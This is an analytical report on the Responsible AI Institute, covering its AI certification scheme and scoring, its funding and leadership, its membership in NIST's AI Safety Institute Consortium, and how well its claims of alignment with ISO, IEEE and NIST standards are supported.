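# The Responsible AI Institute in the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium and in AI standards work

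## The Institute and how AI certification works

The Responsible AI Institute is a non-profit organisation in Austin, Texas, that assesses how companies build, buy and use artificial intelligence. "Responsible AI" is a loose name for AI that is fair, safe, explainable and lawful. The Institute spent several years developing a certification to show that an independent party had checked an AI system against published requirements, but it now awards verification badges instead. In February 2024 it joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research collaboration that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had just set up. The Institute has long said that its certification follows standards from NIST, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE.

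A customer who hears all this could easily conclude that NIST or ISO endorses the mark. How accurate that is depends on what the Institute did in those bodies and on how certification divides the work between several organisations.

### From AI Global to the Responsible AI Institute

The Institute was originally called AI Global. Sources disagree on when it was founded. Its home page now gives 2016, a press release (Responsible AI Institute, 2022) gave 2017, and Cybersecurity Law Report (2023), a trade publication, called it five years old in spring 2023, which would mean about 2018. According to the 2022 release, its founders were the University of Texas at Austin, the insurers USAA and Anthem, the AI company CognitiveScale and the Saxena Foundation. Manoj Saxena, a former general manager of IBM's Watson business, is the founder and chairs the board. According to *Manoj Saxena*, a London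 Tech Week speaker profile, he also founded Trustwise, which makes safety software for generative AI.

AI Global announced its new name and the trial version of its certification at an event at George Washington University. The press release, the Responsible AI Institute's *AI Global Launches Responsible AI Certification Beta, Announces Rebranding*, is undated, but the new name already appears in slides from June 2021, the Responsible AI Institute's *Adopting Responsible AI in Practice* (2021). According to the release, the trial version came from more than two years' work on turning the OECD's five principles for AI into something a company could apply. More than 200 experts helped, with guidance from the World Economic Forum and the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Anthem and CognitiveScale, two of the founders, were among the organisations that helped to design and pilot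 the trial version.

Accreditation, an official body's recognition that a certifier is competent, was part of the plan from early on. The University of Toronto announced the project in *Schwartz Reisman Institute and AI Global to develop global certification mark*, before AI Global was renamed the Responsible AI Institute. In the announcement, Gillian Hadfield of the Schwartz Reisman Institute said the project aimed to be "the first third-party accredited certification for AI systems". *What's in a Name*, the Responsible AI Institute's blog post on its new name, uses much the same wording and adds that the mark was "in beta mode".

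The certification programme took longer than the Institute expected. In its rebranding release, the Institute promised general availability later the same year, but the first pilot, on automated lending in Canada, was still running in spring 2023. The Responsible AI Institute's *Join Visionary Leaders* page still listed the programme as "under-development" in April 2024, two months after the Institute joined the NIST consortium.

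### Members, money and staff

Member companies paid for this work. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, then the Institute's director of partnerships, told Cybersecurity Law Report in spring 2023 that the Institute had no grants or government money and that "it is our industry members that support our work". The Institute had 18 corporate members, and Lefaivre Škopac mentioned Amazon Web Services, Boston Consulting Group, Mastercard and IBM as companies lending their expertise. It had five full-time employees and several fellows and interns, and its website listed 35 advisers and board members.

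Five people was a small staff for an organisation writing certification requirements for several industries and following regulation and standards work in more than one country. Advisers and members did some of the drafting. Members also let the Institute test its assessment on their own AI systems, in what Lefaivre Škopac said were dozens of workshops, and some membership levels included an assessment. The same companies therefore financed the requirements, helped shape them and had their systems assessed against them. Industry contributes to most technical standards, and that is not improper, but it makes it important for someone else to carry out the final audit.

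The Institute's funding has since become somewhat more varied. In February 2025, it announced a pledge from private foundations and a shift from policy work towards tools and badges (Responsible AI Institute, 2025). *RAISE 2026* (Responsible AI Institute, 2026), the programme for its 2026 member meeting, lists incoming research fellows at Imperial College, Cambridge and Stanford whom U.S. Bank is funding. U.S. Bank is also a founding member of the Institute's working group on finance.

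The Institute's leadership changed quickly around the time of the NIST announcement. Ashley Casovan had run the Institute as executive director for about four years, and Seth Dobrin, formerly IBM's global chief AI officer, had joined her as president in November 2022. In October 2023 Var Shankar, a lawyer who had led the policy team, replaced Casovan, who moved to the governing board. Shankar was in charge when the Institute joined the consortium and left three months later. The Institute then appointed Jeff Easley, who had worked in risk management and product development at Goldman Sachs, USAA and PwC, as general manager (Responsible AI Institute, 2024). Easley still held the post in February 2025. Saxena has stayed throughout and in 2026 is founder and executive chairman.

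Individuals can now join the Responsible AI Institute for free, while companies pay for one of three tiers. The lowest tier includes the Institute's frameworks, its forums and a baseline review of a company's readiness. The Institute says the middle tier adds verification of up to two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Strategic partners, the top tier, can have a whole portfolio of agents verified and may chair and sponsor working groups. The Institute also offers them the chance to "influence sector-specific governance". According to its *Membership* page, they can license its methods for use with their own clients. The Institute reports 3,200 members on its home page, but that figure is a poor guide to how many companies pay because individuals can join for free.

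The verification is called TrustX. It classifies an AI system by its autonomy, its authority, its reach into other systems and how long it runs, as the Responsible AI Institute (2026) explained when it extended TrustX to banks in June. It then sets controls in proportion to that classification and collects evidence that they work. In November the Responsible AI Institute (2026) opened a laboratory for testing such controls. The institute calls the results badges and states on its home page that they are not certifications, but its *Who We Are* page still listed certifications among its services in August 2026.

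### Who does what in a certification

An electric kettle illustrates the difference between a badge and a certification. A standards body sets requirements for a safe kettle, such as how hot the handle may get and what must happen when the water boils away. The standard is only a document. A manufacturer can buy a copy, test its own kettle and declare that the kettle complies.

A scheme owner turns the document into a certification by deciding which standard applies, how many kettles go to the laboratory, how often somebody visits the factory, and when a manufacturer loses the right to the mark. A certification body then carries out the checks and signs the certificate. An accreditation body examines the certifier to see whether its staff are competent, its procedures are sound, and it can afford to fail a paying customer. In Canada, the Standards Council of Canada accredits certifiers. One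 organisation can hold two of these roles, and standards bodies sometimes own schemes themselves, but a certificate is worth most when the signer is independent of the manufacturer.

Under the 2023 plan, the Institute owned the certification scheme, whose requirements would draw on standards and regulations written by others. According to Cybersecurity Law Report, once the Standards Council of Canada had approved the scheme, Ernst & Young and other accredited auditors could license it and certify companies' lending systems. The auditors would have to meet ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. A company could also use the Institute's questions as a private checklist, or ask the Institute or a partner for an evaluation with recommendations, but neither option led to the formal certification mark.

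The roles were less separate in practice than on paper. Ernst & Young had helped pilot the trial version, and its head of trusted AI, Cathy Cobey, had joined the Institute's advisory board by the time of the renaming. *AI Certification Working Group Report 2024* (Hadfield, Arai and colleagues, 2024) also lists Cobey as a contributor, along with Casovan and Shankar. In a young field, the same few specialists tend to hold several roles. Still, Ernst & Young was a prospective auditor that had helped develop the scheme it might later audit against, and accreditation bodies exist partly to examine such ties.

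On its home page, the Responsible AI Institute now calls itself "the standard-setter and the verifier", two jobs that the 2023 plan had given to different organisations.

### Certifying a company or certifying one system

A kettle factory can also hold a certificate for its quality management. To earn it, the factory shows an auditor that it keeps records, trains its staff, and investigates and corrects faults. The certificate covers how the factory works, so a buyer cannot infer from it that a particular kettle is safe.

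ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the equivalent for AI. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. A bank with this certificate has shown that it has such a system and follows it. The certificate does not show whether the bank's loan-approval model treats similar applicants alike, which the auditor may never have tested.

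The Institute chose to certify individual AI systems, each for one use. Lefaivre Škopac compared this with the Green Building Council, which rates a particular building rather than the company that owns it. The Institute counted the data, the model and the setting as parts of the system, because the same technique carries different risks in different settings. In American lending, for example, an assessor must consider systemic racial inequality. The first three certifications were for lending, employment decisions and skin disease detection. They shared a core set of questions, but the weights and required documents varied by industry.

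The Institute also had a practical reason for concentrating on systems. Lefaivre Škopac said other groups were already developing standards for whole organisations. Certifying systems made the Institute's certificate more specific than a management-system certificate, but it took much more work because each new use needed its own experts and requirements.

It is hard to claim that the certification follows ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard covers an organisation's management system and the scheme covers AI systems themselves. The Responsible AI Institute did have two assessments of organisations, one for companies that use AI and one for their suppliers, and in 2023 it was considering how to align both with the upcoming standard, but neither led to certification. After the Canadian pilot, the Institute wrote of linking its scheme for systems to ISO/IEC 42001, which is a weaker claim than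 saying the scheme implements the standard. The two kinds of certification also require separate accreditation. Certifiers of management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and certifiers of products under ISO/IEC 17065, so an auditor accredited for one still needs accreditation for the other.

### NIST, SC 42 and IEEE, and four ways of relating to them

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary advice on handling the risks of AI, and NIST does not certify anyone against it.

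ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have jointly written AI standards since 2017 through a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). The committee had published 21 standards by August 2024, according to *ISO Publishes Thought Leadership Feature* (2024), an article from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which runs its secretariat. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, so a non-profit normally takes part in drafting through a national delegation or a liaison organisation.

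IEEE is an international association of engineers that publishes technical standards, including some on AI ethics. It also runs its own AI certification, CertifAIEd, which covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE is therefore a competitor of the Institute as well as a source for it.

An organisation can belong to a standards body or consortium, contribute to its documents, align its own work with them, or hold accreditation. Publicity often conflates these, but each needs separate evidence.

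Membership is the easiest kind of involvement to verify. The body accepts an application, the applicant agrees to the terms, and the body usually keeps a list of members, as NIST (2024) does for its consortium, though the list does not show whether a member has attended any meetings.

An organisation contributes to a document when some of its work goes into it, such as drafting, comments, test results or editing. Acknowledgements and published comments can be evidence of this. Contributors often don't need to be members, since NIST regularly asks the public to comment on its drafts. In its rebranding release, the Institute claimed "active participation in leading international standardization and policy-making efforts" but didn't name a committee or a document, so the claim could refer to years of drafting or to attending some meetings.

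Alignment is an organisation's own statement that its requirements correspond to those in a standard. The body that published the standard has no say in this statement and may not know of it. The Institute describes TrustX as aligned to 17 recognised global standards. A reader could check such a claim with a table that matches each requirement to a clause in the standard, and the claim could be accurate even if none of the standards bodies had approved TrustX.

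Accreditation is the only one of the four in which an outside authority judges whether a certifier is competent to certify. It applies to the certifier and covers a stated scope, which the accreditation body normally publishes. The "accredited" mark that the Institute planned in 2021 therefore needed both good requirements and an auditor whom an accreditation body had approved to certify against them.

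## The NIST consortium, 2024 to 2026

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed NIST to produce a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, guidance on watermarking AI-generated content, and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do. Two days later the government announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The day after that, NIST (2023) called for organisations to join a consortium to support the institute.

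### How NIST chose the members

Any organisation with something to contribute could apply. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the notice in the US government's official journal, asked applicants for a letter of interest describing the role they would play, the expertise they would bring, and the products, services or data they would use. NIST would choose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, and each chosen organisation would then sign a CRADA, a contract for joint research with a federal agency.

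The notice listed many kinds of useful expertise, from red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to psychometrics and economic analysis. AI governance and responsible AI were also listed, so the Institute was eligible. The published procedure did not call for NIST to examine an applicant's products or, in the Institute's case, its certification requirements.

NIST received more than 600 letters by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). On 8 February the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, announced the consortium, which NIST said had more than 200 members. By December it had more than 290, roughly half the number of letters. Some applicants therefore never got in, but because places were first come, first served, membership is weak evidence of the quality of an applicant's work.

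NIST's list of founding members includes the Institute as a full member, while a few organisations, such as Stability AI and Thomson Reuters, were provisional members. Several companies that had backed or worked with the Institute also joined in their own right, including Amazon, IBM, Mastercard, Ernst & Young and U.S. Bank, as did IEEE. These companies could talk to NIST directly and did not need the Institute to represent them.

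### What members agreed to

NIST's template CRADA for the consortium set a fee of $1,000 a year, which even a small non-profit could afford. Members also had to make an intellectual contribution and were expected to join at least one working group. The work covered five areas in 2024: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. Risk management was closest to what the Institute already did for its members.

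If the Institute signed the standard membership terms, it was obliged to contribute to the consortium, but the contract does not show whether it did.

The template also limited what members could publish about the results, and its articles 2.1, 7.4 and 7.5 dealt with endorsement and the use of NIST's name. Those articles matter more for the Institute than for most members because it sells assessments of AI, and it has much to gain if customers believe that a federal standards agency endorses them. A bank in the consortium has much less to gain, since few borrowers will care whether NIST approves of it.

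### The Institute's announcement

In February 2024, the Responsible AI Institute announced its participation in the consortium in a press release that it mostly did not write. Robust Intelligence (2024) published a release with the same headline, apart from the organization's name, and the same opening paragraph, statement from Raimondo and description of the members. RTI International, a non-profit research institute, opened its release almost identically, and part of the shared text also appears in Newswise's *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*, a release from a university research group.

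Some of the wording also matches the subheading of the Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. The department or NIST probably gave new members a text to adapt, although neither has said so. Most of the Institute's release is therefore not evidence of what the Institute in particular intended to do.

The Institute's own part is a short statement by Var Shankar, then its executive director. Shankar welcomed the consortium, called NIST "a key source of authoritative responsible AI guidance" and said that guardrails for AI were urgently necessary. Shankar also said the Institute looked forward to contributing, but did not name a working group, a member of staff or a task. Robust Intelligence was no more specific about its plans, but used its own paragraphs to list earlier work, including a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning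 that it had written with NIST.

The Institute's release ended with its standard description of itself as a provider of assessments, benchmarks and certifications "closely aligned with global standards and emerging regulations". The Institute did not claim that NIST had approved any of them, but it mentioned the government safety consortium and its own certifications, which were still unfinished, on the same page.

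### Looking for a contribution

No public document appears to show what the Institute did in the consortium. Shankar was the only person the Institute had named in connection with it. A GRC World Forums biography for a session on 22 May 2024 already listed Shankar as chief AI and privacy officer at Enzai, a company that helps organisations comply with AI laws. That biography and a later one on the OECD's website, *Var Shankar*, mention expert groups at the OECD and the Brookings Institution but not the NIST consortium. The omission is weak evidence about Shankar's involvement, since the consortium's members are organisations rather than individuals. The Institute does not seem to have publicly named anyone who took over the work.

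Comments on NIST's drafts are easier to check, because NIST publishes lists of the people and organisations that send them. The Institute knew the procedure, having commented on the AI RMF in 2022. Yet it is missing from three lists from 2024:

- In early February, NIST collected responses on its tasks under the executive order. BABL AI, which audits AI systems, sent one, as did the governance software company Credo AI and IEEE. The list also includes Responsible Innovation Labs, which is a different organisation from the Institute.
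- In the spring, NIST took comments on the draft Generative AI Profile, the companion to the AI RMF that the executive order had called for. Credo AI commented again, and so did consortium members as small as Queer in AI.
- At the same time NIST took comments on its draft plan for international work on AI standards. Of the three documents, this was the one closest to the Institute's claims about standards.

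No comparable lists for NIST's 2025 drafts appear to be public, so the same check is not possible for that year.

The Institute may still have contributed despite the missing comments, because members could also give their views inside the consortium. Those views influenced at least one published document, the standards plan, which NIST (2024) revised in response to 57 comments and a discussion with the consortium. NIST credited the consortium as a whole, so there is no way to tell whether the Institute spoke in that discussion or even attended.

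The consortium first met in person at the University of Maryland in December 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* reports that members presented work on evaluating whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and on safeguards against deliberate misuse. They also presented findings on a voluntary template for organisations to report how they manage risk under the Generative AI Profile. The Responsible AI Institute writes assessment questionnaires, so it might well have helped with that template. But NIST again did not say which members had done any of this work, so the Institute's absence from the account is little evidence that it was not involved.

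In January 2025 the Responsible AI Institute (2025) published a review of the previous year. The opening summary highlights its annual event, its awards, a new version of its online hub and its guidance for practitioners, but not the consortium, which the institute had joined eleven months earlier and announced in its own press release.

The contract may partly explain the silence. A member that ran tests or drafted text in a working group may not have been free to publish the results, and NIST released little itself. The 2023 notice had promised "open and transparent" work. By May 2026, however, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly overstated, given NIST's account of the December meeting, but an outsider could not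 have determined what any member did from what NIST had published.

Limits on publishing results explain less about the rest. They did not stop members from disclosing their membership or commenting on drafts in public. In its response on the executive order, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, stated that it had been a member as of January 2024, before NIST announced the list. CDT and many other members also commented publicly on drafts. The Institute could presumably have named its working group without revealing any results.

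The Institute's letter of interest would help clarify what it intended to contribute, because NIST asked every applicant to describe its role. NIST told applicants to leave proprietary information out of these letters, so the Institute would probably lose little by publishing its own. The letter would show only a plan, so evidence of actual work would have to come from minutes, drafts or a statement by NIST.

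### From AI safety to AI adoption

In January 2025 the new Trump administration issued an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and in June the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium set up to support the institute continued, and it kept its old name for almost another year, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. NIST had expected to reopen applications to the consortium in 2025, but in June it was still not accepting new letters of interest. In July the administration's AI Action Plan gave the consortium a part in developing ways to measure AI.

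On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. The consortium's stated purpose in 2023 was to find techniques and metrics that would promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In an otherwise almost identical sentence, NIST (2026) wrote of promoting "the development and use of AI". NIST also wanted the group to encourage the use of AI technology developed in the United States.

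Six task groups replaced the earlier arrangement. The first writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing and evaluating AI systems, which NIST will hand to private standards bodies. The second prepares templates for documenting datasets, models and systems. The third looks for gaps in the science of AI evaluation, and the fourth builds tools for a NIST programme that assesses the risks and effects of AI. The fifth works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on weaknesses of language models such as faulty reasoning and leaks of sensitive information. The sixth, on chemical and biological security, is a group from the consortium's first period that NIST restarted.

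The groups on zero drafts and documentation would suit the Institute, which turns standards into questions for assessors, but there is no sign that it has joined either. A member's suggestions for a zero draft could end up in a text that a standards body then develops into a formal standard.

Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST said they must sign an amendment to their CRADA. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that little had been happening before then.

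### A fixed text for public statements

The amendment also changed what members may say. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, NIST addressed whether an organisation could call itself a member on LinkedIn or say that it was excited to join. The organisation may use only NIST's own text, in which it fills in its name and states that it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science for AI. The text also states that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium and "does not endorse any product or service used".

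Members should make no other public statements about the consortium, and NIST says it will take action if they do. They may reshare announcements on social media if NIST was the original source. They must send NIST a draft of any opinion article or other outside publication for review before it is published.

The Institute's February 2024 release would break these rules. Shankar's statement goes beyond the fixed text, and the description of the Institute's certifications has no disclaimer. The releases by Robust Intelligence and the others would break them too. But these rules come from the 2026 amendment, so they don't make the earlier releases improper or explain why the Institute said so little about the consortium in 2024 and 2025.

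For customers, the required disclaimer is the clearest public statement of what membership means. If a member offers a certificate or badge, NIST has not evaluated that certificate or badge through the consortium and does not endorse it.

NIST also requires each member's CRADA to name everyone who works on the consortium through that member, even those who help only informally or briefly. If the Institute took part under a similar rule in 2024, NIST should have a record of who represented it.

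### Missing from the 2026 list

The Institute is not on the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. The list has about 190 entries, compared with 290 members in December 2024. Newcomers include Boeing, Cloudflare and the University of Texas at Austin, a founder of the Institute.

Many other founding members are gone too. A comparison of the two lists, allowing for changed names, suggests that around 90 of the roughly 220 organisations on the 2024 list, or about two in five, are missing from the later one. They include Accenture, Hugging Face, Stanford's AI research centres, Bank of America and U.S. Bank.

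Among organisations that assess AI or promote its responsible use, the picture is mixed:

| On the 2024 list, missing in October 2026 | On both lists | On the October 2026 list only |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Institute | Credo AI | Holistic AI |
| BABL AI | BSI Group America | Intertek |
| ForHumanity | UL Research Institutes | Modulos |
| EqualAI | Ernst & Young | LatticeFlow |

The Institute's absence is therefore not unusual, and NIST has not removed such organisations from the consortium as a group. Amazon, IBM and Mastercard, which had supported the Institute's work, are still members.

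Neither NIST nor the Institute appears to have publicly explained the absence. NIST sent the amendment to original members whose CRADAs were still active, but there is no public information on whether the Institute's CRADA was active or whether the Institute received or signed an amendment. NIST updates its list on the same web page, and no dated version from between February 2024 and October 2026 seems to be available, so the Institute could have left the consortium at any point in those 32 months.

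## ISO, IEEE and NIST documents in the 2022 certification scheme

The Institute claimed to follow ISO, IEEE and NIST documents well before it joined the NIST consortium. The fullest evidence is in three documents it published in June 2022: a white paper, a guidebook for companies and auditors, and a sample of the certification's questions. These show how the Institute used other bodies' work, which is a separate matter from whether it helped write any of it.

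### Seats in SC 42 and IEEE

The national standards bodies that belong to SC 42 run their own committees to study and comment on its drafts. The US committee is part of INCITS, an organisation for information technology standards. The committee's members can comment on drafts or just follow the work, and INCITS allows all of them to attend SC 42's international meetings. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists IBM, Intel, John Deere and Kaiser Permanente among the participants. As a Texas non-profit, the Institute could presumably have joined too.

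The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Directives Part 1* (2024) sets the rules for Canadian participation in ISO and IEC. The Council was also reviewing the Institute's certification scheme in 2022, but that review did not give the Institute a seat in SC 42.

The other route is liaison, either with the whole committee (category A) or with a single working group (category C). ISO lists 25 organisations in category A and three in category C, and the Institute is in neither. Non-profits can be liaisons. Partnership on AI is in category A, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law is in category C. The current list doesn't show who was a liaison in 2022, but meeting summaries published by SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), name five outside liaisons that SC 42 approved in 2021 and 2022, and the Institute is not one of them. The World Economic Forum is a liaison, and the Institute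 belonged to the Forum's alliance on AI, but there is no sign that the Forum passed the Institute's views to SC 42.

The four officers listed on INCITS's *AI* page come from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft, but the Institute could still have been an ordinary member of the US committee.

People can take part in IEEE standards work as individuals. The roster on IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)* page has about 80 names, 14 of them with "Self" as their affiliation. Nobody on it lists the Institute as their affiliation, though the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law also appears here. Much of the drafting happens in separate working groups. One organiser interviewed by IEEE, for example, had earlier helped develop a recommended practice on how organisations govern AI. Someone from the Institute could have joined such a group under their own name, but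 the short staff biographies that the Institute published in about late 2023 mention no role at ISO or IEEE.

There is no public sign that the Institute has a formal seat in SC 42 or in IEEE's AI standards work. Its closest connections to that work are through individuals. Aurelie Jacquet, an independent consultant, co-chaired the Institute's working group on lending and collections. Jacquet's biography on ISO/IEC JTC 1's page *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 12 and 14 June* lists separate roles as chair of Australia's committee for SC 42 and expert adviser to the Institute. Jacquet could bring a close knowledge of the draft standards to the Institute's lending requirements, but represented Australia at SC 42, not the Institute.

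Craig Shank, who chaired the Institute's Working Council, had been Microsoft's vice-president of standards. That experience was probably useful to the council, which approved certification requirements, but it gave the Institute no standing in any committee.

### The comment on NIST's draft framework

The Institute's best-documented contribution is its comment on the first draft of the AI RMF. Covington's *NIST Releases Draft Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022) lists 29 April 2022 as the deadline for public comments, and the Responsible AI Institute (2022) dated its letter that day. NIST had held a listening session with the Institute's members in January, when the framework was still a concept paper. In April the Institute met with its members again, along with staff from the Standards Council of Canada, to discuss the draft. The participants included auditors, developers,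 and people who worked with AI in banking, insurance and health.

In much of the letter, the Institute asked NIST to be more specific. It found it unclear which parts of the draft were background and which were a method for evaluating an AI system. It wanted definitions, a clear objective for each characteristic of trustworthy AI, guidance on what counts as a best practice, and examples for small companies as well as large ones. It also thought the draft focused more on models than on data.

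Some of the other suggestions would have brought the draft closer to the Institute's own scheme. NIST had divided the characteristics of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. The Institute doubted that the division mattered much, because safety, for instance, can be both a principle and something to test. It proposed adding system operations and consumer protection, two of the six dimensions in its certification. It asked for a fuller mapping between the AI RMF and other frameworks, and said NIST could use the Institute's mapping documents. It also volunteered to help design the AI RMF's profiles, which adapt the framework to particular uses.

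The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, quoted passages from a later draft that resemble some of these requests. They cover a planned knowledge base of terminology and the use of the framework with other guidance on AI risk. The resemblance may not be due to the Institute, whose letter shows that it already knew NIST was planning a resource centre. NIST also received comments from many others, and its *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* page lists well over a dozen organisations, from Accenture to Germany's information security agency. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, wrote that NIST had adopted some of its earlier feedback in the second draft. The Urban Institute's *Comments on NIST Initial Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2022) mention another listening session, so the Responsible AI Institute's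 was not unusual.

The letter contributed detailed advice from people who had to apply such frameworks, but there is no clear evidence that it changed the final AI RMF. Matching wording would not prove that it did, because several commenters may have asked for the same thing and only NIST knows why it made each change.

### The white paper's list of sources

Two months later, *The Responsible AI Certification Program White Paper* (Responsible AI Institute, 2022) listed 17 outside documents in a table, from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to American guidance on model risk in banking. The paper described how each one related to the Implementation Framework, the set of topics from which the Institute wrote the certification's questions.

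In ten of the 17 rows, the framework "incorporates" something from the document. In five, it is "informed by" a document or an organisation's work, and in the other two, the Institute shaped it to "interoperate" with official guidance. Most of these descriptions are modest, since a scheme can incorporate elements of a document and still leave out most of its requirements.

The descriptions for ISO and IEEE appear to be swapped. In the IEEE row, the Institute refers to the requirements of an "under-development standard", which fits ISO's draft standard for AI management systems, the future ISO/IEC 42001. In the ISO row, it refers to *Ethically Aligned Design*, which is an IEEE publication. With the two exchanged, the claims are as follows:

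- **ISO:** the framework draws on the draft management-system standard, covers its requirements and adds further detail.
- **IEEE:** *Ethically Aligned Design* informed the framework "to a significant degree", particularly on explainability, transparency and notification.
- **NIST:** the framework incorporates the AI RMF's requirements as NIST develops them.

None of the three documents was a finished AI standard in June 2022. The ISO document was a committee draft that could still change. The IEEE document's subtitle described it as a vision for putting human well-being first. The NIST document was the first draft of voluntary guidance, so it had no requirements in the strict sense.

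The Institute made its strongest claim about the ISO draft, writing that its framework covered the draft's requirements. But the draft was about managing an organisation, and only two of the scheme's 20 subdimensions are explicitly about governance. The claim would need a clause-by-clause comparison to be convincing.

The Institute's white paper describes translating "globally adopted principles, standards, and regulations" into requirements. The Responsible AI Institute's *Announcing the Release of Our Whitepaper, Certification Guidebook, and Scheme Sample* describes the scheme as aligned with principles, laws, guidelines, research and best practices, but does not list standards. The table supports the second description better.

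### Questions, scores and levels

The scheme had 89 scored questions across six dimensions. The Institute published eight of these questions, worded for hiring systems, in *Responsible AI Certification Program Scheme Document (Sample)* (Responsible AI Institute, 2022). The table below paraphrases one from each dimension.

| Dimension | Subdimensions | Example from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Systems operations | 5 | How much human support does the system have? |
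| Explainability and interpretability | 4 | Can people learn the reasons for an outcome? |
| Accountability | 2 | Has the company reviewed the model's risks and acted on them? |
| Consumer protection | 3 | Does the company explain how it uses people's data? |
| Bias and fairness | 3 | Does anyone on the team know employment discrimination law? |
| Robustness | 3 | What safeguards exist for extreme situations? |

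Before the audit, the company had to show that it could supply the necessary documents. The Institute then added or removed questions to suit the system. The auditor scored each answer 0 ("Needs Improvement"), 1 ("Satisfactory"), 3 ("Good") or 5 ("Excellent"). To pass, a system needed at least half the available points in every dimension. Its overall percentage determined its level: Certified from 50%, Silver from 60%, Gold from 70% and Platinum from 80%. Bonus questions could add points only after a system had passed.

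The results are easiest to see if every question is worth up to five points and every dimension counts equally:

| Answers | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All "Satisfactory" | 20% | Not certified |
| All "Good" | 60% | Silver |
| Half "Good" and half "Excellent" in each dimension | 80% | Platinum |
| Five dimensions at 90%, one at 45% | 82.5% | Not certified |

The label "satisfactory" is misleading, because a system rated satisfactory throughout would fail badly. The last row shows the scheme's main safeguard, which was that a company could not make up for poor work on bias with excellent documentation in other areas.

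The actual scoring was less regular. Several yes-or-no questions had a maximum of three points, so a "yes" earned full marks even though the general rubric called a 3 only "Good". Other questions let a company select several answers. One of these listed five ways to respond to errors, such as notifying users or taking a harmful system offline, each worth five points. The Institute did not explain in the sample how these points combined. If they were added, the question was worth up to 25 points, more than eight of the three-point questions combined. If the maximum was five, a company could get full marks for a single measure.

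The certificate was for a particular AI system, but the evidence consisted of documents, many of them about the people and procedures around the system. The company had to submit a brief description of its arrangements for the question about explaining outcomes, and a profile of the team member with the relevant expertise for the question about discrimination law. None of the eight questions required the auditor to run the system.

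### Tracing a question back to a standard

In the sample, the Institute gave a rationale for every question and cited many laws, reports and guidelines, but only two citations include a section or article number. One is to Article 14 of the EU's proposed AI Act, on human oversight. The other is to section 6.2.3 of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires government bodies to explain to people how and why a decision was made. That section closely matches the question about giving people reasons. Casovan led the Directive's development before running the Institute.

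Neither the AI RMF nor *Ethically Aligned Design* is an ISO, IEEE or NIST standard. The Institute cited the AI RMF on transparency and ways to correct errors, and *Ethically Aligned Design* on subjects such as a "safety mindset", but it cited no numbered section of either. The subjects overlap, but a reader can't tell which passage led to which question or whether the Institute left out anything important.

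The ISO citations are even harder to follow. The Institute attributed a phrase about continually improving "an AI management system" to ISO/IEC 27001, a 2013 standard on information security, and similar wording to ISO 9001, a 2015 standard on quality management. Neither standard is about AI. The phrase would fit the draft of ISO/IEC 42001, which is in the sample's list of references. ISO 9001 is missing from that list, and the only ISO entry dated 2015 is a standard on handling security vulnerabilities. The Institute's citation of "ISO, 2015" for the need to let users report problems could refer to either standard.

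The sample was a preliminary draft, and the full version may have corrected such errors. The Institute had told NIST that it maintained mapping documents. If those matched each question to particular clauses, publishing them would have made the claim much easier to check. The sample supports a claim that ISO, IEEE and NIST publications informed the questions, but it doesn't show that a certified system would meet any of them.

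The Institute set the points using its own judgement. It had studied how Fairtrade, the Marine Stewardship Council, the LEED building certification and others decide who passes, and combined parts of their methods. Some of the scoring choices are open to dispute. A company whose own team built its system and could modify it scored five points, while a company that bought a system it could not modify scored none. The Institute defended this partly with research on product development. In the question on human support, "some" support for most aspects of a system and "no" support for most aspects both scored one point.

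### The Institute as rule-writer, trainer and judge

According to *The Responsible AI Certification Program Guidebook* (Responsible AI Institute, 2022), the Institute wrote the guidebook and the scheme's questions in line with criteria from the International Accreditation Forum and ISO guidance on scheme documents. These explain how to set up a certification of any kind, so they are relevant to whether the scheme was well organised but do not support its requirements on bias or explainability.

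According to the guidebook, the Institute would write the rules, train auditors, and accredit those who completed its courses. This was accreditation in a looser sense than a national body's recognition of a certifier, because the Institute also owned the scheme. A company told to hire an "accredited auditor" could easily confuse the two. Training auditors is still a reasonable job for a scheme owner, who knows the questions best.

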